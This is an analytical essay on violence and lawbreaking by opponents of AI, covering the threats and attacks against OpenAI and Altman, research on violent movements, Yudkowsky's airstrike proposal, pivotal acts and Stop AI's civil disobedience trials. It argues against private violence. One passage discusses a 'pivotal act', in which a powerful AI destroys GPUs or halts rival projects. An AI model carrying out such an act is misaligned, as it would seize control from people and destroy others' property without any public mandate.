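OpenAI had already locked down its San Francisco offices once, in November 2025, over alleged threats by Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. *Η περίεργη εξαφάνιση του Σαμ Κίρχνερ, ακτιβιστή κατά της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2025), in the Greek newspaper ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ, gives the fullest account. On 15 November Kirchner quarrelled with other members about the wording of messages for a protest. That evening he demanded access to the group's money, and when its newly elected leader refused, Kirchner allegedly punched him several times in the head. A few days later Kirchner apologised, but said that the movement was too slow and that he no longer believed nonviolence worked.

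He left the group on 21 November and disappeared. Two people who said they knew him told police he had talked about buying powerful weapons, and he had allegedly threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people. His former colleagues found his flat unlocked and empty, and they warned the police and several AI companies. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* (2025) reproduces a public statement whose writers said they knew of no specific threat and told him that, as far as they knew, he hadn't yet done anything he couldn't come back from. In early December police were still looking for him, and nobody had reported an attack.

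Other incidents happened around the same time, though it isn't clear that fear of extinction had anything to do with them. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, and left a note saying "no data centers". People object to data centres for many reasons, including the price of electricity. Two days after the attack on Altman's home, police arrested two people over a shooting that early reports described as a second attack on him. OpenAI said the shooting had no connection with Altman. Mowshowitz also quotes Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, as saying that an investor had called for violence against him.

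### Would anyone who really believed it turn violent?

Some people say that anyone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would resort to violence. Some accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, taunt their opponents by asking why they haven't attacked anyone if they believe what they say. By this reasoning, opponents who stay peaceful must be insincere, and any attack by one of them proves that the belief is dangerous. Less Wrong readers were already arguing in 2010 and 2011 about whether taking extinction seriously would commit a person to violence.

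Other critics accept that the people they criticise are sincere. The philosopher Émile Torres warned in *Against Longtermism* (2021) that people who believe an astronomically valuable future is at stake may come to think almost any means of protecting it is justified. After the attack in April, some figures in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. His colleague Jason Wolfe publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", then softened his complaint after reading Lehane's full remarks.

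The accusation of insincerity assumes that violence would help. People who believe a disaster is coming have no reason to do something that won't prevent it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which Yudkowsky posted three days after the attack, he points to people who feared in 1945 that nuclear weapons would spread until somebody used them. They didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they were worried, because that wouldn't have changed countries' reasons for building bombs. Many people believe that abortion kills a child, but very few of them have ever attacked a clinic.

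Yudkowsky also accuses his critics of reasoning that a belief must be false if it could be used to argue for violence. He is right that this would be a bad argument, since the danger of believing something has no bearing on whether it is true. But Torres's warning doesn't depend on that argument. Even a true belief can lead some people who hold it to do terrible things, and anyone who spreads it should care about that.

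We can't learn much from one attack about how often this happens. Suppose ten million people think AI may kill everyone, and that one person in a million turns violent each year over whatever preoccupies them. Ten of these believers would turn violent each year even if the belief had no effect. To show that it has an effect, a critic would need to compare believers with similar people who don't hold the belief, and nobody has done that. The defence's claim of acute psychosis makes this case even harder to interpret, although a psychotic person can still take his target from an argument he has read.

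Yudkowsky concludes that a movement's leaders should, and do, ask their followers to behave, but that nobody can expect them to succeed every time when some people are mentally ill. He thinks it would be absurd for humanity to stop discussing a danger to everyone because a disturbed person might overreact. Mowshowitz agrees that the discussion should continue, but he wants the people in it to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think such statements are accurate. The movement would lose very little by this, since a campaigner can say that a company is risking everyone's life without calling its staff child killers.

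### Why Yudkowsky thinks violence would fail

Yudkowsky's main reply to the accusation is that unlawful violence can't stop AI, because no single person or company is essential to building it. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided the work was too dangerous and tried to close the laboratory, Yudkowsky expects Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join other companies. If a government ruined one of those companies, the others would buy the chips it would have used. Many researchers are looking for the next advance, so if one of them died, somebody else would find a different advance a few months later.

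Many campaigns can make progress one step at a time. A group that stops one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air even if every other station stays open. Yudkowsky thinks AI is different, because a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. If 5% of AI research stopped today, he thinks everyone would still die, slightly later. The delay would be shorter than 5%, because the pace of research isn't proportional to the number of people doing it.

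He therefore wants an international ban that covers every country (the next section discusses how states might enforce it). Violence makes a ban harder to get, because it frightens the public and the politicians whose support it needs. He thinks the accelerationists' taunts are evidence of this. If accelerationists expected attacks to slow AI more than discredit its opponents, they would be too frightened to encourage them. This is a shrewd point about people who post taunts in earnest, but it shows only what they expect, and a commenter pointed out that at least one of the posts he quotes was a joke.

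Desperation doesn't make violence any more effective. Yudkowsky imagines a parent whose child has terminal cancer and asks how sure of the diagnosis the parent would have to be before it made sense to start killing puppies. His answer is that certainty doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. A commenter pointed out that this comparison, though clear, is unlikely to persuade anyone who is tempted by violence. Nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, but an attacker may think that Altman is helping to cause the race to build superintelligence and that removing him would gain time. The commenter suggested a parent who sets out to kill smokers or bomb nuclear power stations. These targets are associated with cancer, but attacking them still wouldn't help cure the child.

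### What research has found about violent movements

Yudkowsky says statistics show that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police, but he doesn't cite any, and several readers asked for them. The best-known come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (a 2008 paper and a 2011 book), in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All had large aims, such as overthrowing a government or expelling an occupying army. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is that more people will join a peaceful campaign. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members, four times as many as the average violent one.

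Terrorist groups seem to do much worse. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Max Abrahms (2006) looked at 28 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved 3 of their 42 policy goals, or 7%. Groups that mostly attacked civilians consistently failed. Abrahms argues that people under attack infer a group's aims from its actions, so if it kills civilians, they conclude that it wants to destroy their society, whatever its stated demands, and see no point in making concessions.

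Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. To estimate the effect of violent protest, Wasow compared wetter places with drier ones in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, because rain keeps people off the streets and is unrelated to local politics. He estimates that violent protests moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, which may have been enough to elect Richard Nixon.

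Psychologists have studied the same question by asking people to read about a movement that used either peaceful or violent tactics and then say how much they support it. In a meta-analysis of such experiments, Orazani and colleagues (2021) found more support for the nonviolent movements. In an experiment by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2018), violence by anti-racist protesters reduced support for them and increased support for the white nationalists they were protesting against.

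But violence by one group in a movement may help another. Simpson and colleagues (2022) ran two further experiments, with 2,772 participants, on the animal rights and climate movements. When one faction used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, participants became more supportive of a moderate faction in the same movement because it seemed less extreme by comparison. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that something similar had happened in the past, and that opponents of AI were gaining visibility and leverage even as people condemned their violent fringe.

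Participants in these experiments were told clearly which faction was which. After the attack on Altman's home, some commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist" because he had posted on PauseAI's server. If people can't tell moderates from radicals, the moderates may lose support too. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) studied whether armed groups helped mass nonviolent campaigns active at the same time. They found no overall benefit, and fewer people took part in the peaceful campaigns.

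Michael Dickens, who writes about charity and AI risk, reviewed the research on protest and gave his conclusions in a comment on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't. He was only 40% confident that violent protests backfire, since they might usually make little difference. He found no direct evidence of decent quality on whether a movement does better with a few violent protests than with none, but he guessed that a completely peaceful movement would do best.

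Another commenter was surprised that Dickens could be so confident when his own review said the data were poor. Dickens replied that 80% isn't very confident. He reckoned that one flawless study that only just reached statistical significance should multiply the odds by about five, which would take someone from 50% to a little over 80%. He admitted that he didn't know how much to discount this for flawed methods, or how well laboratory experiments predict real life.

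### How far can we trust these results?

The campaigns that turned violent may have faced harder conditions from the start. If people take up arms mostly where the government shoots peaceful protesters, violent campaigns will fail more often even if violence doesn't cause the failure. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to account for differences between countries, but they may have missed important ones. Their data also leave out small campaigns, so a peaceful movement that never attracted a crowd doesn't count as a failure.

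Abrahms's sample has a different problem. He drew it from a list of organisations still considered a threat in 2001. A group that had already won power would have had no reason to keep fighting, so it would be missing from the list. For example, his data omit the Algerian rebels who used terrorism in their war of independence and were governing the country by 1962.

Campaigns are also hard to classify as violent or nonviolent. Kadivar and Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, point out that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns included riots. They studied 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots made political liberalisation more likely. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) found that after the Los Angeles riot of 1992, local voters became more willing to spend money on public schools.

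A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suspected publication bias, because "Nobody wants to write the 'violent protests work' paper" and no reviewer wants to approve it. The bias could be real, but it doesn't suppress every inconvenient result, since researchers have written and journals have published the papers on riots. The same commenter argued that violent groups that win can intimidate people into not calling them violent, so researchers may classify some of their victories as peaceful. This could happen after a revolution, but it is less plausible for groups in the United States, where the press would be happy to expose them.

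Perhaps the biggest weakness is that most of this research concerns crowds, while the fear about AI is mainly that one or two people will attack a researcher or an executive. Dickens thought the attack on Altman's home was much more like a protest than an uprising. But a riot involves thousands of people, and politicians may respond to it because they worry about what those people will do next. A lone attacker represents nobody, so even if riots sometimes win concessions, he has no reason to expect any.

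### Lone attacks and what replaces their targets

Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, is the closest precedent for a lone campaign against technology. He killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. In 1995 the *Washington Post* published his long essay against industrial society after he promised to stop the bombings in return. His brother recognised the ideas, and police arrested Kaczynski the following year. His views reached a huge audience, but the internet spread to ordinary homes during the same years. It is hard to name anything he slowed down, though a single case can't show that such attacks always fail.

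Attacks on American abortion clinics provide better evidence because there were so many. In *Aftershocks*, Jacobson and Royer (2011) studied more than 300 acts of extreme violence against abortion providers between 1973 and 2003. The attacks reduced abortions in the areas where they happened, but many women travelled to clinics elsewhere, so the overall reduction was much smaller. Yudkowsky mentions abortion as a case in which a local victory achieves something, since a state ban might mean a thousand fewer abortions a year. But AI research can relocate more easily than pregnant women can travel, and if it continues anywhere, the danger remains for everyone.

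Assassinations have sometimes changed a country. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, collected 298 attempts on the lives of national leaders since 1875, of which 59 succeeded. Whether an attempt succeeds is partly luck, so they compared countries where the leader died with those where he survived. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy if an autocrat died than if he survived. The death of a democratic leader made no such difference. This fits Yudkowsky's argument fairly well. An autocrat may hold a system of government together, while a democracy has a successor ready. Similarly, an AI company's board can appoint a new chief executive, and its competitors would carry on if the company couldn't.

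### Is a short delay worth anything?

Yudkowsky writes as though slowing down one company would be worthless, and several readers thought this went too far. One argued that if Google's laboratory closed while Google was ahead, the world might gain months to pass laws or learn how to control AI. Small local successes might also add up, or encourage other places to copy them. The reader was defending lawful local efforts, such as a state banning new data centres, but someone who favours violence could use the same argument.

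Delay has some value on Yudkowsky's own view, because countries need time to negotiate the ban he wants. But a violent attack could also make that ban less likely. Suppose that a ban would lower the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points and that each month of delay lowers it by 0.1 points. An attack that gained a month would then be harmful on balance if it cut the chance of a ban by more than half a percentage point. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a small amount of political damage could outweigh the delay. The attack might also fail to gain the month, since most attempts of this sort cause no delay and end in an arrest.

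Another commenter argued that violence is good at preventing change, even though it is bad at creating it. He said that terrorists in the Middle East have blocked reforms they disliked, and that threats to AI companies might likewise make investors nervous. The reply was that attacks would probably weaken the people inside the companies who argue for safety, because their colleagues would associate them with the attackers. Governments also regard AI as militarily important, so they would defend it, and the new security might well make the work harder for outsiders to inspect.

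Other readers said that violent movements have won. The American revolutionaries fought their government and founded a country that became a superpower, and the Bolsheviks took power in Russia. One commenter added the Weathermen, who bombed American government buildings in the 1970s, because some of them later got good university jobs. Someone replied that what matters is whether the group achieved its goals, not whether its members later had good careers. The American and Russian revolutionaries are better examples, but they had armies, territory and a lot of popular support. Yudkowsky had also limited his claim to states with functioning police, which excludes Russia in 1917.

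The commenter who raised these examples also gave a different reason to avoid violence. A violent uprising hands power to whoever is best at violence, and they may want something quite different from what the movement's founders wanted. If a group did frighten the whole AI industry into stopping, its most ruthless members would then decide which research was allowed, and they would have no particular reason to understand the research or give up the power.

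### Would violence be permitted if it worked?

Some people read Yudkowsky as saying that violence is wrong only because it fails, which would seem to imply that it would be right if it succeeded. Raemon reported in a comment on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that when somebody drew this conclusion on Twitter, Yudkowsky denied having said it and linked to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, his 2008 argument for keeping rules against murder even when breaking them seems right.

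His denial is consistent with what he wrote about failure, since a person can have more than one reason not to do something. It is harder to reconcile with the exception he made in 2022 for an act that really would save the world. Perhaps he thinks that such a killing might be right, but that no one will ever be able to know that a particular killing would save the world. That view is coherent, and it doesn't give anyone permission to kill.

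Mowshowitz is more explicit, writing of violence against AI developers, "It would be immoral even if it were effective." He also defends people who argue only that violence wouldn't work. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, he says, so they explain the less obvious point. He thinks it absurd to accuse them of secretly favouring murder because they didn't add that they would still oppose it if it worked. He compares this to someone who asks their partner, "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and is upset at having had to ask.

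This is convincing as a defence of people's characters. There is also a practical reason to talk about failure. Someone who has already persuaded himself that killing is justified won't be moved by hearing that it is wrong, but he may still care whether it would work. Raemon mentioned that some people who work on AI safety gave this explanation, while saying for the record that trying to murder Altman was evil.

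Arguing against violence on the grounds that it fails invites people to look for exceptions. One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that any act is legitimate if it really lowers the risk of extinction, including killing the people responsible. He didn't claim that violence was currently the right answer, but he wanted Yudkowsky to say when it would be. Anyone who rejects violence only because it fails has to repeat this argument whenever somebody claims to have a plan that would succeed, and may eventually be persuaded by a plan that is clever but wouldn't work. Overstating the case makes this more likely. Another commenter warned that if Yudkowsky says violence does nothing at all, a reader who can think of some small effect may dismiss everything else he says. It would be safer to say that peaceful methods work far better.

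Mowshowitz's "No exceptions" is about political violence, which harms or frightens some people in order to change what others do. Almost everyone would shoot a man to stop him pressing a button that killed everybody, but that would be defence against an attack in progress. When the threat is AI, the two are easy to confuse. The harm lies in the future and depends on thousands of people, so killing one of them can't stop it directly and could "work" only by frightening the rest. The first part of the document that San Francisco police allegedly found on Moreno-Gama was titled "Your Last Warning", which suggests that its author wanted to influence people other than the victim.

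A person killed as a warning could complain of being wronged even if the warning worked. The killer uses his death to frighten others, whereas the passengers on the *Hydro* died as a side effect of stopping something dangerous. Most deontologists regard using someone this way as among the worst ways to treat a person. Consequentialists and many threshold deontologists would still allow it if it were certain to save eight billion people and nothing else could, but nobody has described a real attack on an AI company that comes close to meeting those conditions.

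One reader asked Yudkowsky what people should do if legislation fails, since technology companies have enough money to defeat almost any bill. The reader also asked whether any moral principle makes violence by private citizens always wrong. The only reply on the main point was that private citizens would have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, which is harder than winning a vote. That is true, but it is another argument that violence would fail. A better answer is that the people who oppose a ban are also citizens, many of whom sincerely believe that AI will save lives, and they haven't agreed to let whoever is most frightened decide the question by force. Losing a vote doesn't give anyone the right to kill the winners in a country where people can still campaign for the next vote.

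## Are state force and open lawbreaking different?

Yudkowsky opposes private violence but not all force. He wants governments to ban superhuman AI and, as a last resort, to bomb a data centre that defies the ban. Others have suggested that whoever first controls a powerful enough AI should use it to stop everybody else from building one. Some protesters break the law openly, then wait for the police. People who defend these acts say they are nothing like throwing a firebomb at somebody's house.

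### The airstrike sentence

In March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on the largest training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the large clusters of specialised chips known as GPUs and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

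In the disputed sentence, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence agencies find that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, other countries should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

Opponents soon claimed that Yudkowsky had called for "bombing datacenters", or even for nuking them. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he says that both quotations are fabricated and that a conventional missile would be enough. A commenter pointed out that in a podcast that year Yudkowsky had imagined the United States and China agreeing to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. Yudkowsky has since withdrawn that remark.

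Yudkowsky meant that governments should protect a ban that already covered nearly everyone. The wording matters because "bombing datacenters" could also describe a man who attacks one datacenter with a truck bomb while all the others keep running.

### Force that people can avoid

Yudkowsky argues that in a well-run state, force comes from a few licensed sources whose rules an ordinary person can learn. You can pay your taxes and know that nobody will shoot you. Even a peasant who unjustly has to hand over two-thirds of his harvest can stay safe by obeying the law. With vigilantes, Sam Altman can't find out which strangers have decided that he is dangerous, or what would satisfy them. Under the ban that Yudkowsky wants, Altman would have nothing to fear as long as he didn't build a superintelligence.

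One commenter followed the argument but found it strangely unintuitive, and realised the next day that this was because he lives in Russia. He quoted a Russian proverb, "The severity of the law is compensated by no necessity to follow it". He said that Russia's fraud law covers almost any commerce, that the authorities used it against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and that officials want everyone to be guilty of something so that they can punish whomever they choose. People can't avoid that kind of force by obeying the law.

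Yudkowsky had limited his claim to high-functioning states, so the Russian example doesn't refute him. But his ban has to cover Russia too. A Russian engineer might reasonably fear that officials would use a law against dangerous AI to ruin anyone they disliked. (The commenter thought Putin might support a ban anyway, if somebody convinced him that AI would spoil his hopes of living to 150.)

Another commenter argued that lawful force doesn't have to come from the state. When the English Parliament went to war with Charles I in the 1640s, it claimed to be defending laws that the king was breaking. The American colonists later appealed to rights that English law already recognised. On this view, the claim to be acting lawfully can pass from a government to its opponents. The commenter added that people with no legal way to protect themselves will act in self-defence, and that we shouldn't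 hope they will always hold back.

The commenter is right that wearing a uniform doesn't make force lawful. However, Parliament had elected members, courts and published demands, so people could learn what it wanted from them. Even so, it became less lawful as it won. In December 1648 the army expelled many members of Parliament, and those who remained put the king on trial. A lone attacker who appeals to this precedent doesn't act for any parliament, and the people he attacks can't find out what rules he expects them to follow.

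It is also unclear whether coercion could work on AI as it has on nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky points out that countries slowed the spread of the bomb without a world dictatorship, and says that a ban on smuggling chips to build a superintelligence would hardly affect most people's lives. One reader replied that AI is far more profitable than bombs and easier to start building, so more people would try to evade the rules.

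### Who could avoid the airstrike?

Yudkowsky considers a hard case in which North Korea, which he says may have around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think the possibility should prevent the strike.

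He wants the warning to be blunt because wars often start when one side misreads the other. He mentions a theory that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness. A commenter corrected this, saying that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop. Ribbentrop was sure the British were bluffing, and he had the London embassy send translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. If so, clearer words might not have helped, since a ruler may understand a threat and still not believe it.

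North Korea's ruler could avoid the strike by closing the data centre, but many of the people it might kill have no way to prevent it. A technician whom he orders to work there at night could die in the strike, and a family in Seoul could die if he retaliated against South Korea. Neither has broken any rule, and no rule they could obey would protect them.

Using state force to enforce an AI ban might not be lawful in the ordinary sense. A treaty binds only the countries that join it. Under the United Nations Charter, a country may use force against another only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The United States, China and Russia can each veto an authorisation, so all three would have to accept it, though a ban that any of them rejected would be of little use.

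Countries have bombed dangerous facilities without that approval. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned it for doing so. The attack didn't start a war, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Iraq to begin a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb.

Someone who accepts these risks can still keep the ordinary moral rules for most of the plan. Those rules have never forbidden inspections, fines or arrests under a public law, so Yudkowsky needs no special exception for a ban enforced in these ways, but he does need one for a policy that might kill millions of innocent people. He has moved that exception from individuals to governments, and Walzer had already given governments an exception for supreme emergencies.

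The exception also depends on the same uncertain estimates. Suppose a strike carries a 1% risk of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people, or one million expected deaths. If the data centre has a 10% chance of killing everyone, destroying it prevents 800 million expected deaths. If the chance is only one in 10,000, destroying it prevents 800,000, and the strike does more harm than good. Leaders would have to rely on intelligence agencies to estimate that chance for a single building. In 2003, American and British leaders invaded Iraq after relying on false intelligence that it had weapons of mass destruction.

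Still, there are good reasons to trust governments with this decision more than individuals, because governments would act under safeguards that even a sincere private bomber lacks. Several countries with opposing interests would have to agree on the evidence, so the most frightened person couldn't decide for everyone else. The countries would also announce the rule before anyone broke it.

### Could one company stop all the others?

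A treaty depends on governments, and many people who fear AI have doubted that governments would act in time. Some have considered a plan that wouldn't need them, in which a group builds a very powerful and obedient AI and uses it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Writers on AI risk call this a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says he wouldn't choose this, and offers it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

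Even if nobody died, such an act would destroy other people's property worldwide and deny everyone else a say in their own future. It would also fail Yudkowsky's test for lawful force, because the chips' owners would have no public rule to obey. It closely resembles the seizure of power for the common good that he warned against in 2008.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch argues that intending a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. He objects to the idea that a safety-minded developer should plan to force every other AI project to shut down, even without violence. Outsiders who learn of the plan have reason to treat the developer as a threat, so it loses the cooperation of regulators and other companies. The developer's own staff have to worry about who will control the AI when the plan is carried out, and whether a colleague will use it for something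 else. Rivals who expect to be shut down if they finish second have a reason to hurry.

Suppose two companies are racing to build a powerful AI. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If one rushes, it runs a 10% risk of a disaster that leaves it with nothing, but if it avoids disaster, it has a 70% chance of finishing first. Winning is worth 100 to the company, and coming second to a peaceful rival is worth 80. Being careful is then worth 90 (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80), and rushing is worth 84.6 (0.9 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80)), so it should be careful. Now suppose its rival plans to shut it down, which makes second place worth nothing. Being careful is then worth only 50, while rushing is worth 63. Even if the rival made its plan to keep the world safe, the plan gives the company a reason to take a 10% risk of disaster.

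OpenAI tried to create the opposite incentive in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to help it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. A rival that believed this promise could slow down without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it.

Critch also thinks people who favour pivotal acts make a logical mistake. Even if somebody has to stop dangerous AI projects, it doesn't follow that one developer has to do it alone. In a later post, *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes* (2022), he suggests that many institutions could achieve the same result together. For example, a company might demonstrate a dangerous capability to several governments, which could then agree on limits and inspect one another.

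Yudkowsky replies in *AGI Ruin* that no gentler plan would be enough. He says nobody has named an act mild enough to entrust safely to an AI but powerful enough to prevent a careless developer from destroying the world a year later. If a company shows governments a frightening demonstration and they do nothing, the danger remains. Someone who believes this may think the danger is too great for humanity to heed Critch's concern for trust.

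If governments really won't act, this is a serious reply. But the plan requires an AI that can overpower the whole industry and still reliably does what its makers want, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build one. A company planning a pivotal act therefore damages trust immediately in pursuit of a power it may never safely have. By 2023 he was publicly arguing for a treaty, though he wrote that its adoption would feel like a miracle. A company that did build such an AI could also offer to help governments enforce a public rule. That would answer the objection to private power, but not the fear that those governments would abuse the power.

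### The chain on OpenAI's door

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. By acting openly and accepting the legal consequences, the protester shows respect for the law in general while breaking part of it. Rawls thought this could be justified in a nearly just society if people faced a clear and serious injustice and lawful appeals had already failed. He added that groups with equally good reasons shouldn't all break the law at once, because respect for the law might then collapse.

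Stop AI, the group that wants a permanent ban, has used this tactic against OpenAI since 2024. The group announced that two members would go on trial in January 2025 for twice blocking an OpenAI entrance and once blocking the road outside its offices. They planned to argue that they were justified because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone". The trial didn't take place that month. KALW (2025), a San Francisco radio station, reported on another court date in November. By then, the group had also held a monthly protest and served a subpoena on Altman while he was on stage.

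Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*, the protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters on 22 February 2025 and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so the police issued citations and cut the chain.

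Kaufmyn met Rawls's conditions of publicity and nonviolence, since the protesters acted in plain sight and hurt nobody. However, the District Attorney accused them of endangering public safety, and a locked front door could be dangerous in a fire. Before her trial, Kaufmyn also said she was willing to accept the consequences, which she guessed would be about 30 days in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. She still pleaded her case in court, but accepting punishment doesn't require a protester to agree that she deserves it.

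It is less clear that Kaufmyn had tried everything else before she sat down in front of the door. Guido Reichstadter, one of the two members in the earlier case, later spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and got no response from its chief executive. After Kaufmyn's conviction, however, Stop AI was still turning its attention to city legislators because, she explained, "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". That is a sensible reason to lobby them, but it suggests that she hadn't exhausted lawful appeals.

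Rawls also wanted the injustice to be clear, and was thinking mainly of abuses that the public can recognise, such as denying a minority the vote. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at a press conference before the trial, said that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". If he is right, they are doing a terrible injustice to people who never agreed to the risk. But many people think the danger isn't real, and protesters can't settle that disagreement by appealing to the public's sense of justice.

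A blockade can also be an attempt to force a company to stop. KALW reported that three members who had chained themselves to OpenAI's doors in 2024 wanted to keep employees from getting to work. Rawls treats civil disobedience as a way of addressing the majority, so his account does not cover a protest that tries to win by making work impossible. A chain that the police can quickly cut is mostly symbolic, but if hundreds of people blocked every entrance for a month, they would be imposing a ban that no legislature had passed.

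### The necessity defence

Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime that somebody committed to prevent a greater harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025) tells juries what a defendant has to prove:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
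3. She didn't create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She really believed that the act was necessary.
5. A reasonable person would have believed it too.
6. She hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency.

California courts have allowed the necessity defence for a prisoner who said she escaped to avoid an imminent sexual attack, and for a homeless man who slept in a park because he had nowhere else to go. They are much less willing to allow it for protesters. In *The People v. Wayne Hansen Hsiung* (2026), published by animallaw.info, the Court of Appeal considered the case of an animal rights activist who had led people onto poultry farms to rescue birds. He had consulted a vet and obtained legal opinions, and his group had trained its members. The court decided that this planning showed there was no emergency. It also doubted that he had run out of lawful options, because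 he could have made a sworn complaint to a magistrate.

Protesters who distrust their own judgement ought to consult others, look for alternatives and wait. But under the ruling, the months they spend doing so count as evidence that they weren't facing an emergency. The Court of Appeal accepted that history may vindicate some lawbreakers, but it repeated an earlier judge's advice that they "must be prepared to bear the short-term consequences of their actions". That judge was writing about people who had trespassed at a nuclear missile factory.

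Fear of AI fits the first two elements badly. Even someone who expects extinction within ten years would struggle to argue that it was about to happen on a particular Saturday in February 2025. The police had also offered Kaufmyn a lawful place to protest a few feet away. It is also hard to see how the chain would have prevented the harm. A judge quashed her subpoena for Altman's evidence before the trial, but the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness.

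In June 2026 the jury found her guilty on all four counts. It wasn't persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026). Because of concerns about free speech, the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business. He sentenced her to 14 days, of which she would serve about seven, beginning on 14 August, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Democracy Now! described her as probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI development. Others have since taken similar risks. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office that August after a two-hour occupation.

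The verdict is little evidence of whether AI is dangerous, because a juror could have believed everything Russell said and still thought that locking a door did nothing to reduce the danger. In 2008, by contrast, an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged a coal-fired power station's chimney, after the climate scientist James Hansen testified for them. The activists had argued that they were protecting property elsewhere from climate change, which could count as a lawful excuse under English law.

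Hsiung did win part of his appeal. The court held that his honest but mistaken belief that his rescue was legal could show he lacked the intent required for one kind of trespass. Kaufmyn faced the same charge, among others. But the ruling doesn't help people who commit civil disobedience as Rawls describes it, because they know they are breaking the law.

### What does acting openly change?

Open and nonviolent lawbreaking avoids many of the problems with secret or violent acts, partly because mistakes do less harm. On the invented figures used earlier, only about 2 in 100 people who conclude that they must break a serious rule are right. If 100 such people each block an office door, the 98 who are wrong disrupt a morning's work, whereas if each of them kills somebody, 98 people die needlessly.

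The protester also lets other people check her reasoning. A judge and jury with no stake in her cause hear her reasons, and the public can decide whether they are good ones. She doesn't impose her own estimate of the danger on everyone, since OpenAI reopens the door the same day and legislators remain free to ignore her. Her allies have no reason to suspect that she would deceive them, because she told everybody what she was doing.

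A protester who joins a blockade may still be wrong about AI, or right about AI and wrong about what the blockade achieves. Blocking a road can also harm bystanders, for example by delaying an ambulance. And anyone who defends Stop AI's blockades because the protesters' fear is sincere must also accept a blockade of a regulator's offices by people who sincerely fear that patients will die if AI research slows.

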